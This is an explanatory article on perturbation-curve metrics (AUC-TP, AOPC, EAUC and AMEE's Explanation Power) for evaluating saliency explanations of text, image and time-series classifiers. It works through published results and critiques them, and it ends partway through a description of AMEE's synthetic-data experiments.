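# Area under the accuracy-perturbation curve as a metric for comparing explanation methods

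## How the area under an accuracy curve ranks explanations

The area under the accuracy-perturbation curve is a score for comparing explanation methods, which estimate how much each part of an input mattered to a classifier. A researcher replaces the parts that a method ranks highest with uninformative content, increasing the share replaced at each step, and plots the classifier's accuracy against that share. If the method has found the parts on which the classifier depends, accuracy falls early and little area remains under the curve, so methods with smaller areas rank higher. Text researchers call their version AUC-TP, and time-series researchers call theirs Explanation AUC (EAUC). Image researchers mostly use deletion and insertion scores, which track predicted probability instead of accuracy.

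### Saliency scores and why they disagree

An explanation method gives each part of an input a number, its saliency score. One dataset used in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020) contains the tweet "im soo boredim deffo missing my music channels", labelled "negative". Suppose a classifier labels it correctly. One method might give "boredim" a score of 0.9, "missing" 0.6 and the other words almost nothing, while another ranks "missing" first and "soo" second. These scores are invented, but such disagreement is common. The paper shows several methods giving contradictory explanations for the same tweet and model.

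Explanation methods differ because they compute different quantities. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around the input and reports the coefficients. SHAP divides the predicted probability among the parts of the input by a rule from game theory. Sensitivity analysis measures how steeply the output changes when a part changes slightly. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) redistributes the output backward, layer by layer, to the input. *What is relevant in a text document?* (Arras et al., 2017) compared LRP with sensitivity analysis on 1,165 newsgroup posts and one neural network. The two methods picked the same top word in 81.9% of the posts, but the same top four words in 4.0%.

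Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 of them had often encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction. In a separate online study with 24 data scientists, 86% of the responses showed that participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know how to decide between explanations.

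An explanation usually cannot be checked against a known correct answer, because anyone who could read what the classifier used directly from the classifier would not need the explanation. Human judgement is a poor substitute. Atanasova and colleagues had words that annotators had marked as important, but they treated agreement with the annotators as a separate property because it does not show that the scores explain the model. Bach and colleagues (2015) give a clear example from handwritten digits in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. The blank space at the top of a "4" is evidence for a "4", since a stroke there would make it a "9". When they inverted only high-scoring background pixels, the network's score for the correct digit fell fast. Judged against a mask that marked only the ink as important, those pixels would have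 counted as errors in the explanation.

### The procedure

The accuracy curve tests a ranking against a classifier's behaviour, so it doesn't require a known correct ranking for comparison. It uses a trained classifier, a test set with true labels and the saliency scores for every test input.

1. Rank the parts of each test input from the highest saliency score to the lowest.
2. Choose the perturbation thresholds, for instance 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 percent.
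3. At threshold *k*, replace the top *k* percent of each input with a fill value. This might be a mask token for words, a mean for time steps or grey for pixels.
4. Run the classifier, without retraining it, on the whole altered test set and record its accuracy.
5. Repeat for every threshold, join the points with straight lines and take the area underneath.

Each input has its own ranking, so a 20 percent threshold removes different parts of different inputs. Anything removed at 20 percent is still removed at 40 percent. The scores normally come from the intact input and are not recalculated as more of it is removed. Arras and colleagues computed theirs before deleting any words. Using a series of thresholds also means that researchers don't have to justify a single one, which is why Atanasova and colleagues masked from 0 to 100 percent of the words in steps of ten.

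For the area, write the thresholds as fractions of the input, t₀ = 0 up to tₙ = 1, and the accuracies at those thresholds as a₀ to aₙ. The trapezoidal rule multiplies the width of each strip by the average of the accuracies at its two edges and adds up the strips:

Area = Σ (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) × (aᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ) / 2, for i = 1 to n

With n equal steps this simplifies to:

Area = (1/n) × (a₀/2 + a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ₋₁ + aₙ/2)

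*Robust Explainer Recommendation for Time Series Classification* (Nguyen, Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2023) uses an equivalent formula for EAUC with equal steps. With equal steps, every interior threshold has the same weight, and the two end points each have half that weight. When the steps are unequal, the weight of an interior threshold is half the distance between its neighbours. For example, with thresholds at 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100 percent, the accuracy at 50 percent has a weight of .40 and the accuracy at 10 percent has a weight of .10. Adding thresholds at the start makes the curve more exact there but does not give the early part more weight.

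Here are two explanations, A and B, of the same classifier on the same test set:

| Share replaced | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with A | .90 | .60 | .55 | .50 | .45 | .30 | .54 |
| Accuracy with B | .90 | .80 | .45 | .30 | .30 | .30 | .49 |

For A, the sum is 0.2 × (.45 + .60 + .55 + .50 + .45 + .15) = .54. For B, it is 0.2 × (.45 + .80 + .45 + .30 + .30 + .15) = .49. B ranks first because it has the smaller area.

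The area ranks explanation B above A, even though replacing the top 20 percent of the input lowers the classifier's accuracy by 30 points under A and only 10 under B. The curves cross when about a third of the input has been replaced, and from there accuracy is enough lower under B to outweigh A's early advantage. Nguyen and colleagues treat a sharp drop at 10 or 20 percent as the sign that an explanation has found something meaningful, and by that criterion alone A would look better.

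The final accuracy of .30 does not depend on either explanation. If the inputs have equal length and the fill value is constant, all inputs are identical once every part has been replaced, so the classifier gives them all the same label. Its accuracy is then the share of the test set that has that label. The end points also keep the area above zero. In this example, a curve that dropped to zero at 20 percent and stayed there until 80 percent would still have an area of .12.

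### Two consequences of the formula

Accuracy at each perturbation level is the average, over the test set, of a score that is 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong. The trapezoidal rule is a weighted sum with the same weights for every example, so averaging and integrating can be done in either order. The area under the accuracy curve therefore equals the average of the areas under the individual examples' score curves.

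If the classifier gets an example right with 0 and 20 percent of the input removed and wrong from 40 percent on, the area for that example is 0.2 × (½ + 1) = .30, the midpoint of the interval in which the label changed. If every example started right and changed only once, the area for the test set would be roughly the average share of the input that had to be removed before the classifier erred. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (Hama, Mase and Owen, 2022) interprets a deletion score similarly. An area of .27 for a picture of an albatross means that about 27% of the pixels had to be removed before the network stopped recognizing the bird.

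Real examples are less orderly. The classifier gets some wrong at 40 percent and right again at 60, because the fill value happens to push it towards the true label. It gets a tenth of the test set in the table wrong from the start, and these examples have an area of zero whatever the explanation, unless a replacement happens to correct the prediction. Because the identity gives an area for each example, a researcher can compare A and B example by example and estimate how much of the gap between .54 and .49 is due to the choice of test set.

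The second consequence concerns plain averages. With n equal steps,

Area = ((n + 1)/n) × mean accuracy − (a₀ + aₙ)/(2n)

If all methods share the same first and last points, the subtracted term is the same, so ranking by area gives the same order as ranking by mean accuracy. The mean of the six accuracies is .550 for A and .508 for B. Multiplying by 6/5 and subtracting .12 gives the areas, .54 and .49. Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa (2024) similarly observe in *Visual Explanations and Perturbation-Based Fidelity Metrics for Feature-Based Models* that the area under a curve of accuracy loss is essentially the average loss when both axes are scaled to 1.

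All methods' curves always share the first point, because no input has been perturbed yet. They also share the last point if they run to 100 percent perturbation and the fill value is constant. If the fill is random noise, the last points differ slightly from run to run. If the curves stop early, each method has a different last point, and the two rankings can differ. The rankings can also differ when the steps are unequal.

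### Pixel flipping and AOPC

The procedure grew out of image recognition. Bach and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits whose pixels ran from −1 (white) to 1 (black), and "flipped" pixels by multiplying their values by −1. The network's score for the correct digit dropped sharply when they flipped the highest-scoring pixels first, but slowly when they started with pixels whose scores were near zero. Samek, Binder and colleagues extended the idea to colour photographs in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015; journal publication 2016). They replaced blocks of 9 × 9 pixels with random values and reduced the resulting curve to one number. Arras and colleagues then deleted up to 50 words from each newsgroup post and plotted accuracy against the number deleted.

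The number that Samek and colleagues introduced is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC = average over all images of (1/(L + 1)) × Σ (f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)), for k = 0 to L

Here f is the classifier's score for the class in question, x⁽⁰⁾ is the intact image and x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements. AOPC is the average drop in the score, and a larger value is better. The k = 0 term is always zero, but it counts in the divisor.

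When accuracy replaces f, AOPC equals the starting accuracy minus the mean accuracy. This gives .350 for A and .392 for B, so B again ranks higher. Under the conditions that make area and mean accuracy equivalent, the method with the largest accuracy-based AOPC always has the smallest area.

When f is a probability, AOPC and the area under the accuracy curve can disagree. If a two-class classifier's confidence in the correct class falls from .99 to .55, the score drops by .44 but accuracy stays the same. A fall from .51 to .49 lowers the score by only .02 but makes a correct answer wrong. AOPC also needs no true labels, because Samek and colleagues tracked the score of whichever class the network had predicted. They stopped after 100 blocks, or 15.7% of each image, so their published values describe only the beginning of the curve.

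### Removal orders and points of comparison

The procedure so far removes parts from highest to lowest saliency score, an order called most-relevant-first. Least-relevant-first removes the lowest-scoring parts first, so a good explanation should keep accuracy high for longer, and a larger area is better. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, notes in its online catalogue of explanation metrics that adding the most relevant parts to a blank input is equivalent. For example, adding the top 20 percent of parts to a blank input gives the same result as removing the bottom 80 percent from the original.

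An explanation can score well in one order and badly in the other. Suppose that "boredim" and "missing" are each enough on their own for the classifier to label the tweet negative, and that an explanation ranks "boredim" first and "missing" last. In least-relevant-first order it scores perfectly, because "boredim" stays until the end and keeps the label right. In most-relevant-first order it fails completely, because "missing" stays until the end and also keeps the label right. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove a general version of this for two common measures. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the classifier's score when the top-ranked parts are removed, and sufficiency is the drop when only those parts remain. Each measure corresponds to a single point on one of the two curves, and the two measures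 can rank the same pair of explanations differently.

The meaning of a low score also matters. LRP gives negative scores to words that count as evidence against a class, while sensitivity analysis gives no negative scores. Arras and colleagues took posts that their networks had misclassified and deleted words from least to most relevant, using scores for the true class. Accuracy rose when they used LRP scores, because the deletions removed misleading words. Deletions based on sensitivity analysis had even less effect than random ones, which suggests that its lowest scores mark words that have no effect on the classification.

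Some researchers combine the two perturbation orders into one score. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) uses a degradation score, which is the average of the least-relevant-first curve minus the most-relevant-first curve and ranges from −1 to 1. The score uses a difference because a fill value can disrupt a classifier wherever it is placed, which lowers both curves.

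A random baseline deals with the same worry more simply. The researcher draws the saliency scores at random, runs the whole procedure and compares the areas. The random curve has to come from an actual run, and preferably from several. Arras and colleagues averaged ten. A straight line between the end points, which would give an area of .60 for the table above, is not a safe substitute. Hama and colleagues show that random orderings average out to a straight line when each part of the input adds its own fixed amount to the output, but that interactions between parts change this, and whether a label is right depends on all the parts together.

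Explanation methods sometimes do worse than chance. Samek and colleagues tested sensitivity analysis with the same network on two collections of scene photographs. It beat random ordering, at least at first, on the collection that matched the network's training data, but did worse than random on the other. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification* (2023) reports a dataset on which even the best method, a version of SHAP, scored close to a random explanation.

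The oracle explanation is at the other end of the scale, with saliency scores that come from known ground truth. Such ground truth exists mainly for synthetic data, where researchers chose which stretch of a series would separate the classes, and occasionally for real data that experts have annotated. Nguyen and colleagues expect other methods to fall between the random baseline and the oracle. This is not guaranteed, because the ground truth describes the data, and a classifier may have learned to use only part of the relevant stretch, or something else entirely.

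### Faithfulness and informativeness

An accuracy curve can measure either faithfulness or informativeness, depending on which classifier's accuracy it plots. Faithfulness, as Shanklin and colleagues define it, is the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. Informativeness, the term that Nguyen and colleagues use, is whether the highlighted parts help classifiers in general to identify the class. The calculation is the same for both. To measure faithfulness, the curve has to use the classifier that the method explained, but to measure informativeness it can use a separately trained classifier or a group of them.

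Suppose one classifier has learned to treat the spelling "soo" as a sign of a bad mood. A faithful explanation of its prediction for the tweet ranks "soo" first, and masking that word reduces this classifier's accuracy. Other classifiers trained on the same tweets may not rely on "soo", so the same explanation scores badly with them. An explanation that highlights "boredim" and "missing" would score well with the others but misdescribe the classifier it was meant to explain.

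Whether faithfulness or informativeness matters more depends on the purpose. A developer who suspects that a model relies on a spurious feature needs a faithful explanation. So does a lender in the United States, where the law requires creditors to give the principal reasons for refusing a loan. An informative explanation is more useful to a physiotherapist who wants to know which part of a movement distinguishes a correct exercise from a faulty one.

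The literature does not always distinguish faithfulness from informativeness. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Classification* describes the framework of Nguyen and colleagues as a measure of faithfulness, but the framework uses the accuracies of a set of independent classifiers. Under the definitions above, it measures informativeness, because those classifiers may rely on quite different parts of a series than the classifier being explained.

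## Text classification: the threshold-performance area of 2020

Atanasova and colleagues introduced the area under the threshold-performance curve (AUC-TP) in November 2020 as a measure of faithfulness. Faithfulness was one of five properties on which they compared explanation methods for text. The others were agreement with human annotators, how well the explanation scores reveal the classifier's confidence, consistency between similar models, and consistency between similar inputs.

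### The experiment

The study used three English datasets. In e-SNLI, a classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The other two datasets are for classifying the sentiment of film reviews and tweets. On each dataset, the study trained three kinds of neural network: a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for short word patterns; an LSTM, which reads a text in sequence; and BERT, a transformer pre-trained on a large body of text. It trained each network five times from different random seeds and reported averages.

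| Dataset | Test examples | Average tokens | F1, BERT | F1, CNN | F1, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 9,824 | 27.4 | .892 | .768 | .793 |
| Film reviews | 199 | 834.9 | .856 | .773 | .567 |
| Tweets | 2,748 | 20.5 | .781 | .730 | .727 |

Tokens are words or pieces of words. The F1 scores are for the intact test sets.

The explanation methods fall into three groups. Three methods use gradients, the slope of the output with respect to the input. The simplest uses the gradient alone, input-times-gradient multiplies it by the input, and guided backpropagation discards negative gradients on the way back through the network. Two methods perturb the input. Occlusion blanks one token at a time and records the change in the output, and Shapley sampling averages a token's effect over a fixed number of random combinations of the other tokens. The third group, explanation by simplification,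 contains only LIME.

Each 10 percent step masks about two tokens in a tweet but more than 80 in a film review. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, fewer than the average review contains.

### Which quantity the table reports

The paper's formula does not match its results table. In the formula, the height of the curve at each threshold is the intact score minus the masked score. That is a drop in performance, so a larger area should mean a better explanation, but according to the table's caption, lower is better.

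The published numbers show that the table reports the area under the performance curve, as in the procedure described earlier, and that the formula is misprinted. If thresholds run from 0 to 1, the area under the drop is the intact score minus the area under the score itself. On film reviews, the LSTM starts at an F1 of .567, and the table gives it areas from 35.87 to 46.00 on a scale of 0 to 100. If those were areas under the drop, its average F1 under masking would be between .11 and .21, yet a classifier that gives every review the same label gets about .33. If they are areas under the F1 curve, its average F1 is between .36 and .46, which is plausible.

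The performance measure is macro F1 rather than accuracy. The F1 score for a class combines the share of the classifier's predictions of that class that are right with the share of the class's true members that it finds. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of these scores over all classes. Using it changes the bottom of the curve. With two equally common classes, a classifier that always predicts the same class has an accuracy of .50 but a macro F1 of .33, because the class it never predicts contributes zero. With three equally common classes, the figures are .33 and .17.

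Macro F1 also rules out the example-by-example comparison that an accuracy area allows, because F1 is calculated from counts over the whole test set and is not defined for a single tweet.

### The results

Lower is better throughout. "Mean" and "L2" are two ways of turning a gradient into one score per token.

| Method | BERT, e-SNLI | BERT, reviews | BERT, tweets | CNN, e-SNLI | CNN, reviews | CNN, tweets | LSTM, e-SNLI | LSTM, reviews | LSTM, tweets |
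|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley sampling | 56.05 | 65.84 | 52.99 | 51.78 | 59.69 | 64.72 | 51.05 | 44.05 | 53.97 |
| LIME | 48.14 | 59.04 | 42.17 | 56.16 | 59.09 | 65.78 | 51.93 | 44.41 | 54.95 |
| Occlusion | 55.24 | 69.00 | 52.23 | 54.32 | 59.86 | 61.17 | 54.73 | 45.01 | 48.68 |
| Plain gradient, mean | 37.98 | 49.32 | 39.20 | 34.26 | 49.61 | 35.70 | 38.29 | 35.98 | 37.20 |
| Plain gradient, L2 | 38.01 | 49.05 | 39.29 | 34.16 | 49.04 | 35.67 | 38.26 | 36.22 | 37.23 |
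| Input-times-gradient, mean | 56.98 | 64.47 | 55.52 | 47.06 | 62.05 | 64.45 | 49.52 | 43.57 | 48.71 |
| Input-times-gradient, L2 | 37.05 | 50.22 | 37.04 | 31.55 | 49.20 | 35.86 | 37.95 | 36.03 | 36.75 |
| Guided backpropagation, mean | 53.43 | 67.68 | 57.56 | 47.68 | 67.03 | 44.93 | 44.48 | 46.00 | 43.72 |
| Guided backpropagation, L2 | 38.01 | 49.47 | 39.26 | 34.16 | 49.80 | 35.60 | 38.17 | 35.87 | 37.21 |

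The random baseline has one value per dataset: 56.05 for e-SNLI, 49.26 for film reviews and 56.45 for tweets.

The clearest success is input-times-gradient with L2 on e-SNLI, where BERT's area is 37.05, against 56.05 for random scores. If BERT gives a constant answer once everything is masked, these areas correspond to an average F1 of about .35 and .56 between 10 and 90 percent masking. The standard deviations over the five training runs are 2.29 and 0.71, too small for random variation in training to explain the gap.

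On film reviews with BERT, no method clearly beats random, and several score 10 to 20 points worse. The best method, the plain gradient with L2, scores 49.05, only 0.21 below random. Its standard deviation over five runs is 9.16, which gives the average a standard error of about 4 points. LIME's standard deviation is 13.7. Atanasova and colleagues suspect that the length of the reviews is the cause. A long review usually repeats its verdict, so a classifier can lose many sentiment words and still find others.

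Part of the spread probably comes from the networks, because a network that performs poorly under masking will do so whichever explanation method is used. Comparing two methods within each training run would remove that part, but this comparison can't be made from the published averages and standard deviations.

The cell for Shapley sampling with BERT on e-SNLI looks like a copying error. Its area of 56.05 and standard deviation of 0.71 are both identical to the random baseline's. Two separate measurements are unlikely to match that closely, so the cell is poor evidence about Shapley sampling.

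### Mean and L2 aggregation

This version of BERT represents each token as a list of 768 numbers, and a gradient method produces one gradient entry for each number. To rank tokens, a researcher has to reduce each token's 768 entries to a single score. The score can be the mean of the entries or their L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squares and so measures size and ignores sign.

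The mean and the L2 norm can rank tokens in opposite orders. Suppose the gradient is (3, −3) for one token and (1, 1) for another. The means are 0 and 1, so the second token ranks higher. The L2 norms are 4.24 and 1.41, so the first token ranks higher.

On e-SNLI with BERT, using L2 instead of the mean to reduce to a single number moves input-times-gradient from last place among the nine versions (56.98) to first (37.05). Across all nine pairs of network and dataset, switching from the mean to L2 lowers the area for input-times-gradient and guided backpropagation by between 6 and 29 points. The three gradient methods with L2 never differ by more than 3 points on the same network and dataset, so the choice between the mean and L2 matters much more here than the choice between gradient methods.

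Atanasova and colleagues suggest that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between tokens. But smoothing alone can't explain why the plain gradient does equally well with the mean and with L2. A better explanation is that their plain gradient used absolute values, which can't cancel when averaged. On e-SNLI with BERT, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation have the same L2 result, 38.01 with a standard deviation of 2.19, and their L2 results also match each other with the CNN. This suggests that the two methods produced gradients of the same size. With the mean, however, their BERT results are 37.98 and 53.43, as one would expect if only the plain gradient dropped the signs before averaging.

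### One random baseline for three networks

The table gives one random baseline per dataset, although the area depends on the network as well as the ranking. An accuracy or F1 curve starts at the network's score before masking, and networks respond differently to masking. A single random value is correct for agreement with annotators, because random scores match the annotations equally well regardless of the network.

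The LSTM on film reviews shows the problem most clearly. Its F1 is .567 before any masking, and always predicting the same class gives .333. A straight line between those two values has an area of 45.0. The corresponding line would have an area of 55.3 for the CNN and 59.5 for BERT. These lines are not random baselines, but they show how much the starting score alone can change the area.

With the LSTM, all nine versions score below the shared random value of 49.26, including occlusion at 45.01 and guided backpropagation with the mean at 46.00. This does not show that they beat random scores on that network, because the LSTM had little F1 to lose and its own random baseline may well be lower. The best areas, around 36, are close to the 34.5 that would result if F1 fell to .333 at the first masking step and stayed there. Only random masking of the same LSTM could show how much of this strong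 effect is due to the ranking. Comparing areas between networks raises the same difficulty, and later researchers proposed a normalisation to address it.

### Are gradient methods the most faithful?

A gradient method has the lowest area for every network and dataset, and Atanasova and colleagues conclude that gradient methods are the most faithful of those they tested. However, the table divides more neatly between versions that measure only size and versions that keep a sign. The four that measure only size (the three with L2, and the plain gradient with the mean) rank ahead of the five that keep a sign in all nine columns. Among those five, LIME is best in four columns and a gradient method in the other five, so gradients have no consistent advantage when the sign is kept.

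Signed scores do surprisingly badly. Masking tokens in order of signed score removes the evidence for a class first and the evidence against it last, so the classifier's performance should fall quickly. The CNN's results on tweets are especially hard to explain. LIME's area of 65.78 implies an average F1 of about .68 between 10 and 90 percent masking, against .730 for intact tweets, even though an average tweet has only two tokens left at 90 percent. Yet LIME's scores agreed with human annotators more than random scores did (.737 against .573).

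An F1 that stays so high is more typical of least-relevant-first removal. A reversed sign, or scores computed for the wrong class, could produce that pattern. Neither would explain every result, because LIME does fairly well with BERT on tweets, at 42.17. Until someone reruns the comparison with signed and absolute versions of every method, the table supports only the conclusion that, for short texts, the size of a gradient was a good guide to which tokens these networks' performance depended on. It is weak evidence against LIME, occlusion or Shapley values in general.

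*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) left LIME and SHAP out of its comparison, citing the 2020 study to support its claim that such methods are inefficient and unreliable.

### Later tests on transformers

DecompX explains a transformer's predictions by splitting the internal representation of each token into contributions from every input token and carrying these through all the layers to the output. This produces a signed score for each token and class. Modarressi and colleagues masked the highest-scoring tokens and averaged BERT's accuracy over the masking levels. Under the conditions described earlier, this plain average ranks methods in the same order as a trapezoidal area.

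On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, average accuracy was 40.80% with DecompX, 64.48% with integrated gradients (which sum gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one) and 66.69% with input-times-gradient. DecompX also had the lowest average on the other three datasets, by a smaller margin of 3.6 to 8.2 points over the next method. The gradient methods in this comparison used the L2 norm, so these results cast further doubt on the idea that signed scores are at a disadvantage. Modarressi and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Bastings and colleagues in which neither the mean nor the L2 norm was consistently better.

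The test was repeated in the opposite order on SST-2. With only the top 10% of tokens left, accuracy fell from 92.89% by 2.64 points under DecompX and by 15.6 points under the best gradient method. DecompX therefore did well in both removal orders.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, had already applied AUC-TP to models with attention, the mechanism that weights some tokens more than others. They defined it as the area under the raw performance curve, where lower values are better. Their thresholds were 0, 5 and 10 percent, then every 10 percent up to 90. They averaged the results over three ways of replacing tokens: deleting them, setting the attention paid to them to zero, and using a mask token.

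Unlike the 2020 table, theirs has a separate random baseline for each of two groups of models:

| Method | Simpler attention models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | .570 | .581 |
| Raw attention | .422 | .477 |
| Input-times-gradient | .386 | .560 |
| Integrated gradients | .345 | .551 |
| Attention-times-gradient, last layer | .352 | .538 |
| Attention-times-gradient, all layers | not applicable | .451 |

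Integrated gradients came first on the simpler models but were barely better than random on the transformers. Input-times-gradient, which had given the best result for BERT on e-SNLI in 2020, was also barely better than random on the transformers. The two studies are not directly comparable, because the transformers that Liu and colleagues used answered questions about pictures, and some of the "tokens" were image regions. Still, the reversal is a reason not to assume that a ranking of explanation methods for one kind of model and task will hold for another.

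### What the area misses about sign

Liu and colleagues raised the more basic objection that AUC-TP does not detect whether an explanation gets the direction of a word's effect right. In a review that contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage", the first phrase counts against a negative prediction and the second supports it. Raw attention gives both phrases a positive weight, which suggests that both support the prediction.

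Their violation test checks the direction for one token per example:

1. Find the token whose score has the largest absolute value.
2. Remove it and measure the change in the model's confidence in its original prediction.
3. Count a violation if the change contradicts the sign of the score, for instance if confidence rises after the removal of a token with a positive score.

On transformers, raw attention had a better (lower) AUC-TP than attention-times-gradient from the last layer, .477 against .538, but a much worse violation rate, 45.4% against 28.7%. Random scores had a violation rate of 46.8%, so raw attention was little better than chance at identifying direction. When Liu and colleagues grouped examples by how often violations occurred, the groups had very similar AUC-TP values.

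They attribute this to the number of tokens involved, since one wrong sign at the top of a ranking has little effect on a measure that involves removing most of the input. The use of labels adds to the problem. If a prediction is already correct, removing a word that counted against it makes the model more confident but leaves the prediction correct, so the accuracy curve stays flat, just as it would after the removal of an irrelevant word.

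The violation test is also limited because it uses only one token to evaluate an explanation. Removing that token can change the model's confidence because the altered text is unfamiliar to the model, rather than because of the token's meaning. The test therefore complements the threshold-performance area but can't replace it.

*Behind the [MASK]* (2026), a study of dementia detection from transcripts, deals with sign by testing two rankings of tokens. One orders them by how strongly they point towards dementia, and the other by the size of their effect in either direction. For each ranking, the researchers mask the top tokens, measure the change in the predicted probability of dementia, then restore the tokens and check whether the prediction recovers. Applying both rankings to the 2020 methods would show how much of the methods' order was due to sign.

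### Word rankings in 2026

Recent studies of text often measure changes in predicted probability instead of accuracy or F1. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) averages the change in prediction over a series of masking steps. It compares explanations that score single tokens, pairs of tokens, or pairs of longer spans. Masking the top five pairs would remove more text than masking the top five tokens, so it adjusts the number of steps for each input until every type of explanation covers the same number of tokens.

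Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, return to an area. They audited typed decision models, which receive a text, a question and a list of options, and return a probability for each option. To explain a decision, they remove each word in turn and record how far the probability of the chosen option falls. They then delete words cumulatively, starting with the one that caused the largest fall. The height of the curve after a share x of the words has gone is:

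D(x) = min(1, probability after deletion / original probability)

They approximate the area on an 11-point grid, as fine as the 2020 grid, and compare it with the area for words deleted in random order. They divide the probability of the chosen option by its original value, so a fall from .90 to .45 puts the curve at .50. Dividing makes every curve start at 1, which removes the difference in starting level that distorted the LSTM's comparison with the random baseline. It also makes true labels unnecessary. However, the cap at 1 hides any rise in probability after a word that opposed the decision is deleted.

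The 11 points are less precise on short texts because the number of deleted words is rounded down. A six-word request produces only seven different inputs, so some inputs count at two grid points and others at one. Tweets and e-SNLI sentences have 20 to 27 tokens, so each 10 percent step removes at least two tokens on average.

A low area is also easier to achieve here than in a comparison of independent methods, because word deletion both produces the ranking and tests it. Brom and Weigang therefore consider the comparison with random order essential and treat the measure as a lower standard than tests that retrain the model on altered inputs.

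They used the area to test whether more confident decisions have more faithful explanations. A right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one in 80 to 96% of pairs, depending on the model. The rank correlation between confidence and the faithfulness of the explanation stayed between -.38 and .38. A user who kept only the confident decisions would have fewer wrong answers, but could not count on more faithful explanations.

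## Time series: the AMEE framework and its referee classifiers

AMEE (Model-Agnostic Explanation Evaluation) tests explanations of time-series classifiers on other models, whereas Brom and Weigang tested each explanation on the model it explained. Nguyen and colleagues train separate classifiers, called referees, on the same task. An explanation ranks well if the referees lose accuracy when its highest-scoring time steps are replaced. This lets researchers compare explanations of quite different models, or compare a method with a human expert's annotation.

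### The 2020 predecessor

*A Model-Agnostic Approach to Quantifying the Informativeness of Explanation Methods* (Nguyen, Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2020) described a simpler version with three referees. They added Gaussian noise to the highest-scoring time steps, recorded a referee's accuracy at each perturbation threshold, and used the trapezoidal rule to compute the area under the resulting curve, which they called eLoss. To judge a single explanation, they also added noise to the lowest-scoring steps and counted the explanation as informative if this second area was larger than the first.

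Added noise can leave most of the signal intact. In one illustration, a series has ten values between 222 and 465, and noise at the 20 percent threshold changes the two highest-scoring values from 257 to 258 and from 405 to 400. Changes that small will rarely alter a classifier's output.

They planned to add other kinds of perturbation, a random baseline and more varied referees in future work, and AMEE has all of these. They also wanted to separate a referee's robustness to noise from the quality of the explanation, which remains difficult.

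### From accuracy curves to Explanation Power

AMEE replaces values instead of adding noise to them. It runs the procedure once with each of four fill values:

- **Local mean:** the average of all series at that time step.
- **Local Gaussian:** a random draw from a normal distribution with the mean and variance at that time step.
- **Global mean:** the average over all series and all time steps.
- **Global Gaussian:** a random draw from a normal distribution with the global mean and variance.

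The local fills usually change a series less than the global ones. If every series peaks at step 30, the local mean there is high, so the altered series keeps its general shape, whereas the global mean would leave a dip in the peak.

AMEE has five candidate referees. 1NN-DTW gives a series the label of the most similar training series, after allowing for stretches in time. MrSEQL turns a series into strings of symbols and looks for substrings that help distinguish the classes, and WEASEL 2.0 does something similar with frequency patterns. ROCKET applies thousands of random filters and feeds the results to a linear classifier. ResNet is a deep convolutional network.

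To become a referee, a candidate needs at least the average accuracy of all five candidates, and that average must be better than chance. If the average is above .90, the threshold is .90, so that a good classifier is not excluded for being slightly worse than excellent ones. On the hardest synthetic dataset, the accuracies are .51, .64, .73, .80 and .87, which average .71, so three candidates qualify. With the published accuracies, the rule admits between two and five referees per dataset.

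The calculation then has five steps:

1. For every combination of explanation method, referee and fill value, calculate the EAUC with the trapezoidal rule for equal steps.
2. For each pair of referee and fill value, rescale the areas across the methods: (EAUC − lowest) / (highest − lowest). The best method gets 0 and the worst gets 1.
3. Average each method's rescaled areas over all the pairs.
4. Rescale these averages in the same way, again from 0 to 1.
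5. Subtract the result from 1, so that higher is better. This is the Explanation Power.

With five referees and four fill values, each method has 20 areas. Nguyen and colleagues give a smaller example with three referees and two fill values, so each method has six. The rescaled areas for SHAP applied to ROCKET average (.43 + .26 + .69 + .42 + .33 + .67) / 6 = .47.

The paper defines the last step in two ways. In the text, Explanation Power is 1 minus the result of step 4. The printed algorithm also calculates step 4, but then subtracts the step 3 average from 1 instead, which would give the method in the example a power of .53. Under the text's definition, its power depends on the lowest and highest averages among the methods. If these were .10 and .60, its power would be 1 − (.47 − .10)/.50 = .26. Both definitions rank the methods in the same order. The published results follow the text,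 because every AMEE table row has a method at 0.00 and another at 1.00. The printed algorithm would produce this only if one method were worst, and another best, under every referee and fill value.

### Tests on synthetic series

Nguyen and colleagues first tested AMEE on ten two-class datasets with known salient regions. Each series has 50 time steps and comes from one of five random processes. Every value in the salient region is raised by 1 in the positive class and lowered by 1 in the negative class. The region is either the middle 30 percent of the series ("Small Middle") or a stretch of 10 percent ("Rare Time"). Each dataset has 500 training series and 100 test series.

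The AMEE experiments compared eight explanation methods with a random baseline and an oracle. GradientSHAP and integrated gradients use the gradients of a neural network. Four more come from applying LIME and SHAP to both MrSEQL and ROCKET. The last two, MrSEQL-SM and RidgeCV-SM, take their scores directly from the weights of a linear model.

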